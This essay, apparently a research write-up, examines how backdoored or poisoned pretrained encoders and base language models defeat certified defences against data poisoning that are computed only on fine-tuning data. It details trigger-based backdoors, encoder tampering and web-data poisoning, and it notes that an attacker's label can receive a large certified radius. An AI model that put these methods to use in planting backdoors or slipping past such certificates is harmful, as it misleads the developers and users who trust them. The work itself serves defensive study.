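# Poisoned pretrained encoders and the limits of certificates computed on fine-tuning data

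## Pretrained encoders, poisoning and certificates: the background

A pretrained encoder, also called a backbone, is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Similar photographs get similar vectors, so a developer can build a classifier for a particular task, called a downstream classifier, by training a small model on top of an existing encoder. Someone else has usually trained the encoder on a very large collection of pictures, called the pretraining data, most of which have only captions or no labels at all and which are often scraped from the web. The developer supplies a much smaller labelled set, called the fine-tuning data.

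Anyone who can tamper with the pretraining data, the fine-tuning data or the encoder itself may be able to plant errors in the classifier. This tampering is called poisoning. Since about 2020, researchers have devised methods that prove, for a single prediction, that no poisoning below a stated amount could change it. Each proof, called a poisoning certificate, covers one particular dataset. A certificate for the fine-tuning data does not cover tampering that happened before the developer received the encoder.

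Developers use encoders trained by others because training one takes a lot of computation. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that the largest convolutional network in OpenAI's CLIP family of encoders took 18 days to train on 592 GPUs. Adapting a trained network takes far less computation, in many cases a few hours on a single GPU, according to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017).

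### How an encoder learns without labels

Many encoders are trained with contrastive learning. The training algorithm receives pairs of items that belong together and adjusts the network's weights so that the two members of a pair get similar vectors and items from different pairs get dissimilar ones. The pairs replace labels, so nobody has to write down what each picture shows.

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, made their pairs out of single images. Their method, SimCLR, takes a batch of N images and produces two altered copies, or views, of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Two views of the same image form a matching pair, and the other 2(N − 1) views in the batch serve as the non-matching examples. For a view i whose partner is j, the quantity that training reduces is

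$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here z_i is the vector for view i, and sim is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The temperature τ is a constant that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The sum runs over every other view in the batch, the partner included. Take a toy batch of two images, hence four views, with τ at 0.5. If a view has similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each of the other two, the loss is about 0.34. If all three similarities are equal, it is about 1.10. Training moves the weights from the second situation towards the first, over and over, for every pair. (SimCLR computes z by passing the feature vector through a small extra network. That network goes in the bin after training, and the encoder remains.)

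Radford and colleagues applied the same idea to images and their captions. They gathered 400 million image–caption pairs from public sources on the internet by searching for text that contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, with at most 20,000 pairs for each. Their model, CLIP, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that are trained together and map into the same vector space. A batch of N pairs, where N was 32,768, gives N² possible image–caption combinations, of which only N are real. The loss has the same form as SimCLR's but applies in both directions, matching each image to its own caption among the N in the batch and each caption to its own image.

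This objective does not test whether a caption is true of its picture. If a photograph of a stop sign has the caption "speed limit", training pulls the two vectors together just as it would for a correct pair. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, point out that no human reviews such scraped data before training. Automated cleaning removes duplicates and obvious noise, but its designers did not intend it as a security measure.

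### Three ways to use an encoder

A zero-shot classifier needs no labelled examples, but it does need a text encoder, so the method works with CLIP and not with SimCLR. The developer writes one sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a stop sign", and runs the sentences through the text encoder. The classifier assigns a new picture to the class whose sentence has the vector most similar to the picture's. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes of object, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy without any of the 1.28 million labelled training pictures. The zero-shot classifier was weak on the German traffic-sign benchmark. The released version of that dataset does not appear to include class names, so the CLIP team had to find out what the signs were.

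To train a linear probe, the developer runs the fine-tuning images through the frozen encoder and trains a linear classifier on the resulting feature vectors. A probe on CLIP's features raised accuracy on ImageNet to 85.4%, and on German traffic signs it beat a probe on the strongest ImageNet-trained network by 14.7%. Some developers train a small neural network on the frozen features instead, or retrain only the last few layers of a downloaded network. In either case, the layers that extract the features keep the weights they came with.

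Full fine-tuning continues training the whole network on the labelled data, and is the only one of these methods that changes the encoder's weights. It also gives better accuracy on most image datasets, but Radford and colleagues chose linear probes for their comparisons because fine-tuning can compensate for what an encoder failed to learn and so hide the failure. Fine-tuning might remove a planted flaw, or it might leave the flaw in place while every accuracy figure improves, and only experiments can show which. With a zero-shot classifier or a linear probe, the flaw stays in the encoder.

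### Targeted poisoning, backdoors and triggers

A classifier that reads road signs for a car makes a convenient example, and Gu and colleagues built one. Their network sorted American road signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added to its training data copies of the sign pictures with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note pasted on, and labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. After training, the network read 90.3% of the stop signs that bore the square as speed-limit signs. On ordinary pictures its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. The team then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards, for safety's sake.)

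The planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and the yellow square is its trigger. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label, here 90.3%. Such an attack is hard to notice because developers judge a classifier by its accuracy on held-out test pictures, none of which carry the trigger.

Targeted poisoning needs no trigger. The attacker picks one input, say a photograph of the stop sign at a certain junction, and tampers with the training data so that the classifier labels that photograph as a speed limit. The classifier still labels other stop signs correctly, with or without stickers. Because each attack concerns a single input, measuring its success takes many repetitions. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and measured the fraction that gave the attacked image the label they wanted.

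The American standards institute NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, distinguishes targeted and backdoor poisoning from availability poisoning, which degrades a model's overall performance. Availability attacks usually show up in standard performance metrics, whereas targeted and backdoor attacks affect a small set of inputs and barely change the average.

### Two kinds of attacker

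When a classifier uses a pretrained encoder, an attacker can plant a backdoor in the encoder without touching the classifier. For example, the attacker only needs to make the encoder map any sign with a yellow square on it to roughly the feature vector of a speed-limit sign. The developer's classifier, even if trained on clean, correctly labelled data, will then label those signs as speed-limit signs.

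Some attackers can alter the encoder's weights directly. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes two of them, a service provider who plants a backdoor in its own encoder before giving it to customers, and an outsider who downloads a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it, for instance on GitHub. Either attacker needs only a collection of unlabelled images and one or more images of the target class, which for a speed-limit sign anyone can find online. Neither has access to the developer's fine-tuning data or control over the developer's training. Jia and colleagues state that their attack applies only when the developer takes the encoder from an untrusted source. The damage can still spread widely because many classifiers may use the same encoder, and Gong (2023), in *Big Security Issues of Big Foundation Models*, calls an insecure encoder a "single point of failure". NIST uses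 the term supply-chain model poisoning for tampering with models, or parts of models, that a supplier provides, and describes the design of models robust to it as a critical open problem.

The other kind of attacker never touches the weights, but puts pictures and captions on the web for a scraper to collect. In the version that Carlini and Terzis study, the attacker can add a small number of examples to the pretraining data but controls nothing that comes later, including the labels of the eventual task. The attacker can only try to shift where the encoder places an image, in the hope that the downstream classifier errs. Carlini and Terzis estimate that the poisoning rates earlier attacks needed would mean modifying a million images in CLIP's pretraining data, which they consider unrealistic. They therefore looked at attackers who can poison 100 to 10,000 times fewer images, which comes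 to between 100 and 10,000.

Poisoning web data and editing an encoder's weights directly call for different defences. An attacker who poisons web data has to act through particular training examples, so the encoder's developer can try to filter those examples or limit the influence of any small group of them. Neither measure helps against someone who edits the weights after training. The downstream developer sees the same thing in both cases, a file of weights that performs well on ordinary tests.

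### What a certificate promises

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) defines a certificate as a lower bound, computed separately for each test input, on the amount of tampering with the training data needed to change the classifier's prediction for that input. Inserting or deleting one training example counts as one change, so altering a picture or its label counts as two, a deletion and an insertion. The certified radius is the largest number of changes that the proof covers. For example, if the classifier labels a photograph "stop" with a certified radius of 20, then the same training procedure, run on any dataset that differs from the developer's by at most 20 insertions and deletions, gives a classifier that also labels the photograph "stop". An attack with 21 changes might or might not succeed, since the radius is only a lower bound.

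A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, even if it is wrong, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that have at least a given certified radius. Levine and Feizi tested their method, in which many classifiers trained on separate slices of the data vote, on the German traffic sign dataset (39,209 training pictures, 43 classes). It classified 89.2% of the test pictures correctly, and its certified accuracy at a radius of 20 was about 50%. Twenty changes are about 0.05% of the training set, enough to alter ten pictures. Certified accuracy is a strict measure because it allows the attacker a different set of 20 changes for each test picture, whereas a real attacker has to choose one tampered dataset for all of them.

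Most defences against poisoning come without such a proof. Researchers test them against known attacks, and a stronger attack may later defeat them. NIST's catalogue describes how this happened to defences against adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters at test time. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting such inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented 13 more defences. Those cases do not involve poisoning, but *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) cites the same risk of stronger future attacks as a reason for wanting proofs against poisoned data. If its premises are true, a certificate holds for every change within its radius, including changes that nobody has thought of yet.

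### The clean-backbone assumption

One of those premises, for a certificate over fine-tuning data, is the clean-backbone assumption that the attacker had no influence on the encoder. Levine and Feizi's main method does not need this assumption, because each voting classifier trains from scratch on its own part of the data. Their second method is for attackers who can change only labels, so it trusts the images. It trains one SimCLR encoder on all of them and builds every voting classifier on that encoder's features. With the same number of voters, accuracy on the traffic signs rises from 89.2% to 97.1%, which makes a shared encoder attractive to anyone who wants both certificates and good accuracy. In their experiment the encoder learns from the same images whose labels are under attack, so the developer at least has those images. With a downloaded encoder, the developer must trust hundreds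 of millions of images they have never seen and everyone who handled the weights before the download.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that voting-based certificates protect against backdoors on the assumption that a trigger does nothing unless the attacker has also poisoned some of the training data. This assumption is reasonable for a classifier trained from scratch on a known dataset, but it fails when the trigger already works inside a pretrained encoder.

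Suppose a developer downloads an encoder, trains a traffic-sign classifier on its features, and certifies that the classifier will still label a clean photograph of a stop sign "stop" after up to 20 changes to the fine-tuning data. Nobody has tampered with that data, and the proof is correct. Then somebody sticks a yellow square on the sign, which triggers a backdoor in the encoder. How much assurance did the certificate give, and what kind of guarantee would have given more?

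## What certificates over fine-tuning data prove, and what they take for granted

The developer's certificate for the stop sign, with its radius of 20, rests on a counting argument. Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation gives the simplest version, and several later certificates for classifiers built on pretrained models reuse or adapt it. All of these certificates assume that the attacker can change the fine-tuning data only up to some limit and that the rest of the procedure, including any pretrained model, stays fixed.

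### One changed example, one changed vote

The method first splits the training set into parts, say 100. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example into a whole number, decides which part each example goes to. For pictures, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and divide by the number of parts, and the remainder gives the part. Each example's part depends only on the example itself, so inserting a picture doesn't move any of the others. If the developer instead assigned pictures to the parts in rotation, inserting one at the start would shift every later picture into the next part.

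The developer then trains 100 separate classifiers, one on each part. All 100 vote on a new photograph, and the class with the most votes wins. A tie goes to whichever class comes first in the list of classes. The proof compares the votes before and after an attack, so a classifier whose data has not changed must vote the same way both times. Neural-network training usually involves random choices, so Levine and Feizi make it repeatable by sorting each part's examples before training and fixing the random seed.

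Inserting or deleting one example changes the contents of one part, so it changes at most one classifier and one vote. The most damaging change moves a vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which cuts the winner's lead by two. If the winner has V1 votes and the runner-up has V2, the lead after k changes is still at least V1 − V2 − 2k. The prediction therefore survives any k changes as long as

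$$V_1 - V_2 \geq 2k + 1$$

Suppose 80 classifiers vote "stop" and 20 vote "speed limit". The lead is 60, so k can be 29. After 29 switched votes the count is 51 to 49, and the prediction is still "stop". After 30 it is 50 to 50, and the class listed first wins. Levine and Feizi's formula therefore gives a radius of 30 if "stop" comes first and 29 if "speed limit" does. Altering a picture counts as two changes, so a radius of 29 covers only 14 altered pictures. The count is also pessimistic, since it treats one bad example as enough to give the attacker control of a whole classifier.

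The developer does not need to start from a clean dataset. If somebody has already added 29 pictures to the training data, the untampered dataset is 29 deletions away from the current one, so training on it would have given the same label.

Written out, the theorem for a training set D and an input x is

$$g(D', x) = g(D, x) \quad \text{for every } D' \text{ with } |D \ominus D'| \leq \rho(x)$$

Here g(D, x) is the class that wins the vote on x when the developer trains on D, D ⊖ D′ is the set of examples in exactly one of the two datasets, and ρ(x) is the radius. The theorem fixes the input, the hash function, the number of parts, and the training procedure f that turns a part into a classifier, so only D′ varies. In Levine and Feizi's main method, f trains each classifier from scratch.

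But the theorem allows any repeatable f. The developer could choose an f that runs each part's pictures through a downloaded encoder and fits a linear classifier to the features. That procedure is also repeatable, so the votes count as before and the theorem still holds. The encoder's weights are now part of f, which is the same on both sides of the equation.

### Why a pretrained encoder makes the radius larger

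Developers have a strong reason to make that choice. Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about half the number of parts, so a large radius needs many parts, which leaves each classifier with little data. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, Levine and Feizi first used 50 parts of about 1,000 pictures. Single classifiers were right 56.4% of the time and the vote 70.2%, and half of the test pictures were both correct and certified against nine changes. With 250 parts, single classifiers were right 35.2% of the time, and half of the test pictures were correct and certified against only five changes. With 1,000 parts, each classifier learned from about 50 pictures and was right 23.2% of the time. The vote was right 44.5% of the time, so fewer than half of the test pictures could be both correct and certified at any radius.

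Good features change these figures greatly. In Levine and Feizi's second method, the 1,000 classifiers shared a SimCLR encoder, and each trained on about 50 labelled pictures. Single classifiers were right 75.8% of the time, the vote reached 89.0%, and the median certificate covered 392 flipped labels. That certificate is not directly comparable with the nine insertions and deletions, because the second method assumes an attacker who can change labels but not pictures. The gain in accuracy is still real. Using pretrained features is also about as old as the certificates. Levine and Feizi compare their result with Rosenfeld and colleagues' certificate against label flips, also from 2020, which used SimCLR features for CIFAR-10 and had a median of 175 flips.

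Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a general rule. If the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to label an input correctly, then no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N, to within a constant factor. Above that number, an attacker who knows the true distribution of the data could reduce any learner's chance of the right answer to the level of guessing.

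Part of the case for the rule is a short calculation about two possible worlds in which the input x has different correct labels. δ measures how far apart the two distributions of training data are (0 if identical, 1 if they never overlap). A learner needs on the order of 1/δ examples to tell the worlds apart. An attacker needs to change about δN examples out of N to make data from one world look like data from the other. If n is about 1/δ, then δN is about N/n. The calculation supports the conjecture without proving it in general, and the full proofs cover only particular kinds of task.

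Suppose the learner has a perfect pretrained encoder, which places all pictures of a class together and keeps the classes apart. The learner only has to learn the name of each cluster. It still needs a number of examples proportional to the number of classes, and an attacker can defeat any defence by poisoning a share of the data inversely proportional to the number of classes. In the German traffic sign dataset, for example, the 43 classes have about 900 training pictures each on average. An attacker who can relabel all the pictures in two average-sized classes, about 1,800 in total, can swap their names. A perfect encoder therefore allows a larger certified radius, but the number of classes still limits it.

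With voting, a learner that needs less data allows a larger certified radius. This follows from counting the parts and needs no conjecture. With 50,000 fine-tuning examples and a learner that needs 1,000 of them, the data can be split into 50 parts, so the radius is at most 25. If the learner needs only 100, there can be 500 parts and a radius of up to 250. Wang and colleagues tested this without pretraining, by giving the classifiers better data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of each picture). On CIFAR-10 the improved classifiers matched the old accuracy with half the data, so the number of parts could double, and the number of changes the certificates covered roughly doubled too. On the traffic signs the classifiers needed only a quarter to a third of the data, and the number of changes covered more than tripled.

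Pretraining serves the same purpose in a different way. A linear probe on CLIP features can do well with a handful of labelled pictures because the encoder has already learned from 400 million others, which are not included in N. The developer gets a larger radius over the fine-tuning data by relying on a far larger dataset that the certificate does not cover.

### FCert: distances instead of votes

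A developer with only five labelled pictures of each class has little data to split among voters. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) provides a certificate for this setting, called few-shot classification, without using voters. It relies on the encoder to place a test picture near labelled pictures of the right class and far from those of other classes.

The developer runs the test picture and all the labelled pictures through the encoder and measures the distance from the test picture's feature vector to each of the others. For each class, FCert sorts the K distances from smallest to largest, discards the K′ smallest and the K′ largest, and averages the rest:

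$$R = \frac{1}{K - 2K'} \sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'} d_i$$

FCert predicts the class with the smallest R. R is a trimmed mean of distances, a standard tool for limiting the influence of outliers. An attacker can place a poisoned picture at any distance, but FCert tends to discard extreme distances.

The proof asks how far an attacker who replaces T pictures in a class can move that average. To make the predicted class look as distant as possible, the attacker replaces its T nearest pictures with very distant ones. Every remaining distance then moves T places down the sorted list, and the average runs over larger values. For a rival class the attacker does the reverse. As long as T is no more than K′, the worst cases are

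$$\overline{R} = \frac{1}{K-2K'} \sum_{i=K'+1+T}^{K-K'+T} d_i \qquad\qquad \underline{R} = \frac{1}{K-2K'} \sum_{i=K'+1-T}^{K-K'-T} d_i$$

with the upper limit on the left for the predicted class and the lower limit on the right for a rival. If the predicted class's upper limit is below the lower limit of every rival, no attack of that size changes the label.

With five pictures per class and two distances trimmed from each end, only the middle distance remains. Suppose the test photograph lies at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from the "stop" pictures and 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 from the "speed limit" pictures. Without an attack, the middle distances are 3 and 8, so "stop" wins. Now suppose an attacker can replace two pictures in each class. The worst attack replaces the "stop" pictures at 1 and 2 with very distant ones, which raises the middle "stop" distance to 5. It also replaces the "speed limit"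 pictures at 9 and 10 with very close ones, which lowers the middle "speed limit" distance to 6. "Stop" still wins, so the prediction is certified against two poisoned pictures in each class. Replacing a picture counts as one change here but as two in Deep Partition Aggregation.

An attacker who controlled three pictures in each class would control the middle distance in both lists. The attacker could, for example, label three copies of the test photograph "speed limit", each at distance 0, and label three distant pictures "stop". With five examples per class, the certificate can therefore tolerate at most two poisoned pictures per class, whatever the distances. That is still a large fraction of the data, ten of the 25 labelled pictures in a task with five classes.

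Wang and colleagues also prove that their radius is tight. For any prediction there is an attack with one more poisoned picture than the radius allows that either changes the label or produces a tie, so nobody can certify more for this classifier without extra assumptions. This is a claim about attacks on the labelled pictures. The full statement is

$$M(x; D, g) = M(x; D_p, g) \quad \text{for every } D_p \in B(D, T^*)$$

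where M is the predicted label, T\* is the radius, and B(D, T\*) is the set of all labelled sets that an attacker can make from D by replacing up to T\* pictures in each class. The encoder is g, and the same g stands on both sides. Wang and colleagues in fact drop it from the notation early on, for simplicity. Their attacker knows every weight in the encoder but cannot change any of them, since they take its provider as trusted.

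Wang and colleagues tested FCert with CLIP and with DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta trained on 142 million pictures. FCert's certified accuracy, which holds against any attack of the stated size, was higher than the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe under one specific attack. The comparison is strong because a better attack could only lower the probe's accuracy. The tests were small, with 20 batches of one test picture per class, or 100 pictures in the default setting of five classes. The researchers also tried fine-tuning the whole encoder on the few training examples, but it did badly in some settings, which they attributed to overfitting. In this kind of task, the encoder therefore usually keeps its original weights. For text, they used feature vectors from Google's PaLM-2 and from OpenAI, both through a web interface. In that case, the g in the proof is a service on someone else's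 computers, and the developer cannot inspect its weights.

### Adding the class names

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents LeFCert, a method that uses CLIP's text encoder, which FCert ignores. LeFCert scores each class by combining the test picture's distances to the labelled pictures with how well the test picture matches a text description of the class. The text counts for more when the labelled pictures of a class lie close to their description. LeFCert then trims the extremes and derives upper and lower limits, much as FCert does.

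On CIFAR-FS, a few-shot benchmark, with five classes and ten pictures per class, LeFCert classified 98% of test pictures correctly without poisoning, against 88% for FCert. On Tiered-ImageNet with three poisoned pictures in total, its certified accuracy was 92%, against 70% for FCert. One likely reason is that the attacker in this setting can replace labelled pictures but cannot change the text descriptions or the vectors CLIP gives them, so giving the text more weight in the score reduces the attacker's influence.

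The collective variant of LeFCert models the attacker's budget more realistically by assuming that the attacker must use one poisoned dataset against a whole group of test images. On CIFAR-FS with four poisoned images, it certified 94%, compared with 37% for FCert. Much of that difference comes from the easier threat model, since FCert certifies each image separately.

LeFCert's guarantee again covers every labelled set that an attacker can produce by changing at most T examples, and the predicted label must be the same for all of them. The vectors in the score come from CLIP's image and text encoders. Neither encoder depends on the labelled set, so the certificate treats both as fixed. LeFCert therefore requires trust in one more pretrained network than FCert does.

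### Five hundred adapters on one language model

A language model writes a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token affects the ones after it, so a certificate for the fifth token may not hold if the attacker can change the second. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) therefore split the fine-tuning data into parts and train a model on each, as Deep Partition Aggregation does. The models vote on every token in turn, and the certificate uses the smallest radius over the stretch of text.

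Ghitu and Wicker also certify a weaker property than an unchanged answer, because many changes to a text do no harm. Suppose 100 models vote on the first word of some cleaning advice, and 45 choose "You", 40 choose "To" and 15 choose "Please". The lead is five votes, so the usual certificate covers just two changed votes. But if the developer only wants to keep out one harmful word that has no votes yet, the attacker has to raise that word above both "You" and "To". The fastest way is to take votes from "You" until it is level with "To", and then from both. That takes 29 changed votes, which leave the harmful word with 29 and the other two with 28 each. They call an unchanged answer stability and the exclusion of harmful words validity, and they certify validity with an algorithm called Targeted Partition Aggregation.

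Their largest experiment tested software agents that choose which tool to call. They split 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 parts of 100 examples. On each part they trained a separate LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay frozen. The model was OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion weights. For the median test prompt, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to force a different valid tool call. The highest possible value with 500 adapters voting is 250. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning.

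A median so close to the maximum implies that nearly all 500 adapters made the same choice on a typical prompt. Each was trained on 100 examples, fewer than the number of tools, so much of their agreement probably comes from the pretrained model they share. Such agreement gives a large radius whatever its cause.

The main drawback is slow inference. One GPU running the 500 adapters in sequence took 150 seconds to answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for the plain model, although running them in parallel on enough GPUs would bring the time back down. Training adapters only for the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but the median radius fell to 163 and accuracy to 54%.

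The proof covers every dataset in

$$B_r(D) = \{D' : |D \,\triangle\, D'| \leq r\}$$

where the triangle means the same as Levine and Feizi's ⊖, and D is the 50,000 tool-calling examples. OLMo's own training data appears nowhere in the definition. Its weights are the starting point of all 500 training runs and stay the same for every D′. Ghitu and Wicker are explicit about a similar limit in a second set of experiments, in which they split a dataset of human preferences between answers into 20 parts. They write that those certificates are specific to manipulation of the preference data.

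In the second set of experiments, Ghitu and Wicker also tested voting against a real attack. They poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that a fixed question at the end of a prompt would make the model bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla. On OLMo-1B, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time with a single model and 5.7% with 20 models voting. The certificates cover far less than 10% poison, so voting can help well beyond its proven radius. But this backdoor came in through the data they had split among the voters, whereas a backdoor already in OLMo would have been in all 20. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the challenges that remain open.

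### Encoders are not the only pretrained part

*Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) defends against an attacker who leaves every label correct but makes changes to the training pictures that are too faint to see. The defence adds heavy noise to the entire training set, cleans it with a diffusion model (a network that has learned to remove random noise from pictures), and trains a classifier on the result. It repeats this many times with fresh noise and lets the classifiers vote. If the vote is lopsided despite the noise, a much smaller change by an attacker cannot overturn it. The argument comes from randomized smoothing, a technique for certifying predictions against altered inputs, but here the noise is added to the training data.

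If σ is the strength of the noise and p is a cautious estimate of the winning class's share of the vote, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, with σ at 0.25 and p at 0.9, the radius is about 0.32. The radius limits the combined size of the changes to all the pictures, not the number of pictures changed, on a scale where a single colour value runs from −1 to 1. Visible changes to a single picture would exceed it. Because p is estimated from a finite number of votes, the guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, which the developer chooses in advance.

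Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10, at 15 seconds each. Their accuracy ranged from 92% down to 58%, depending on the noise. The defence did much better against actual attacks than its small certified radii suggest. In one test, where the developer adapted a pretrained network, the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded every time without the defence and 4% of the time with light noise. Accuracy dropped only from 93.5% to 93.3%.

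This certificate covers every version of the training set whose total distance from the original is within the radius, but the diffusion model is the same for all of them. Hong and colleagues used an off-the-shelf diffusion model, and every training picture passes through it before the classifier is trained, so whoever trained the denoiser has influenced all of the training data. Lai and colleagues also use a diffusion denoiser in a variant of LeFCert for faint changes, so that certificate involves three pretrained networks.

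Hong and colleagues also recover some of the accuracy lost to the noise by starting the classifier from pretrained weights. They point out that the guarantee still holds, which is correct because their proof works for any training procedure, whatever weights it starts from.

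## How a poisoned encoder leaves the certificate true and useless

A classifier built on a pretrained encoder works in two steps. The encoder g turns a picture x into a feature vector g(x), and a classifier h, trained on the fine-tuning data D, turns that vector into a label, h(g(x)). The encoder actually enters twice, because h also learned from vectors that g produced. Writing h with both subscripts makes this visible, and the certificate from Deep Partition Aggregation then reads

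$$h_{D',g}(g(x)) = h_{D,g}(g(x)) \quad \text{for every } D' \text{ with } |D \ominus D'| \leq \rho_g(x)$$

where h stands for all the voters together. The radius ρ also has a subscript g, since the developer computes it from votes on g's features, and another encoder would give other votes. The theorem requires only that g stays the same. It holds for an encoder that turns every picture into random numbers, and it holds for an encoder that an attacker built.

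### A certificate for the attacker's label

Let x ⊕ t be the stop-sign photograph with the yellow square stuck on the sign. Suppose the downloaded encoder has a backdoor that maps any sign with the square to a vector among those of speed-limit signs. The 100 voters learned from clean, correctly labelled pictures that vectors in that region mean "speed limit", so all 100 give x ⊕ t that label.

A lead of 100 votes gives a radius of 49, whereas the 80 to 20 vote for "stop" on the clean photograph gave 29. (The tie-breaking rule can add one to either figure.) The wrong label has a larger certified radius than the right label had, and its proof is correct. The prediction would still be "speed limit" even if up to 49 examples in the fine-tuning data were changed.

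This answers half of the question about the developer who certified the clean photograph. The certificate covered x, but the car's camera captured x ⊕ t, a different input with its own certificate.

A unanimous vote is the worst case. If the square switched only 70 of the 100 votes to the wrong label, that label's radius would be 19, and with fewer than 50 the attack would fail. But the voters are likely to agree because they all receive the same vector. Levine and Feizi give each voter a different random seed, because they found that this makes the voters' outputs less correlated and the final vote more accurate. Different seeds do not correct an error in the shared vector. Good fine-tuning data does not help either, since a voter that has learned the speed-limit region well is more likely to give the attacker's label.

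The radius also limits how the developer can fix the problem. Suppose the developer learns of the attack and adds 49 photographs of stop signs with yellow squares on them, labeled "stop", to the fine-tuning data. Each new picture lands in one part, so at most 49 votes change, and the count is still at least 51 to 49 for "speed limit". The theorem covers every dataset within 49 changes, whoever makes them, so a repair this small provably fails to change the prediction.

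FCert, which compares trimmed averages of distances, behaves the same way. In the earlier example with five labelled pictures per class, a backdoor that swapped the two lists of distances would give "speed limit" the same maximum certificate that "stop" had, which tolerates two poisoned pictures in each class. The proof of that radius assumes only a limit on how many pictures the attacker can replace. The predicted label is correct because the test picture is near its true class, and a backdoor removes that nearness.

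A large radius on a wrong label matters more if people see the radius and act on it, as Ghitu and Wicker propose they should. In their illustration, an assistant is about to transfer money to a client through an external tool. Coloured highlights mark the words that an attacker could not have altered with fewer than 250 changes to the dataset, and red would mark insecure details for the user to check by hand. Suppose the frozen language model under the 500 adapters had a backdoor that survived adapter training. A trigger in the prompt could lead nearly all 500 to choose the attacker's tool call, and the user would see it highlighted as well protected. Their experiments do not include a poisoned base model, so how often an adapter would keep such a backdoor is an open question. If most adapters kept it, counting their choices would offer no protection.

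### One pretraining example can reach every vote

So far we have assumed a bad encoder that stays fixed. But an attacker can post pictures and captions on the web for a scraper to collect, so the developer would also like a guarantee against changes to the pretraining data. Let P be the pretraining data and A the pretraining procedure, so that g = A(P). The prediction now depends on both P and the fine-tuning data D, but the certificate holds P fixed and covers only changes to D.

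Could the same vote certify changes to P? The proof of Deep Partition Aggregation depends on one changed example reaching only one vote. If one change could affect up to m votes, the lead after k changes could shrink by 2mk, and the condition for a stable prediction would become

$$V_1 - V_2 \geq 2mk + 1$$

For a fine-tuning example, m is 1. For a pretraining example, m is 100, because changing P can change g, which all 100 voters use both in training and when they vote. Covering even one pretraining change would require a lead of at least 201 votes, but the lead cannot exceed 100, so the guaranteed radius for pretraining changes is zero. Adding voters does not help, because the lead among n voters on one encoder is at most n, and covering one change requires a lead of at least 2n + 1.

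The vote-counting argument proves robustness to zero changes in the pretraining set P, which is less than a classifier would really withstand. Adding one harmless photo to 400 million pictures would change the encoder's weights slightly and presumably leave nearly all the votes the same. But the argument has no limit on how far the features can move when P changes by one example, so it has to allow for the worst case. For some inputs, the real outcome is close to that worst case. Carlini and Terzis sometimes got a chosen picture misclassified by adding three pairs to a pretraining set of three million. For those pictures, under that training run, no valid certificate could have exceeded two insertions.

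FCert's proof fails at the same point. It relies on the fact that an attacker who replaces T pictures in a class changes at most T of that class's distances. But one changed pretraining example can alter g, and therefore the test picture's vector, which is used to compute every distance. In a task with five classes of five pictures each, all 25 distances can change at once.

Levine and Feizi avoided this problem in their method for label-flipping attacks, in which all the voters share one SimCLR encoder. The encoder learns only from the pictures, which a label-flipping attacker cannot change. The proof also requires the pictures to be fixed, because the method sorts them and assigns them to the parts in rotation, so an inserted picture could change most of the parts. This justification for sharing an encoder no longer holds when a developer downloads one and then certifies against arbitrary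 changes to the fine-tuning data.

### The published figures barely move

A developer might still hope that a poisoned encoder would show up as a worse score. Certified accuracy at radius T, over a test set S of pictures with known labels, is

$$\mathrm{CA}(T) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,y) \in S} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}(x) = y] \cdot \mathbb{1}[\rho(x) \geq T]$$

where ŷ(x) is the predicted label. Each symbol 1[·] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

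The pictures in S are ordinary, so if a backdoored encoder gives ordinary pictures the same vectors as a clean encoder would, every term of the sum is the same and so is the score. In practice the vectors differ a little. Carlini and Terzis report that none of the models they poisoned or backdoored had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy than normal. This is evidence about plain accuracy. Extending it to certified accuracy is an inference, because certified accuracy also depends on how large the leads are. A clumsy backdoor might narrow the leads on clean pictures without changing the winners, which would lower certified accuracy but not plain accuracy. A developer would notice the drop only by comparing against a clean version of the encoder.

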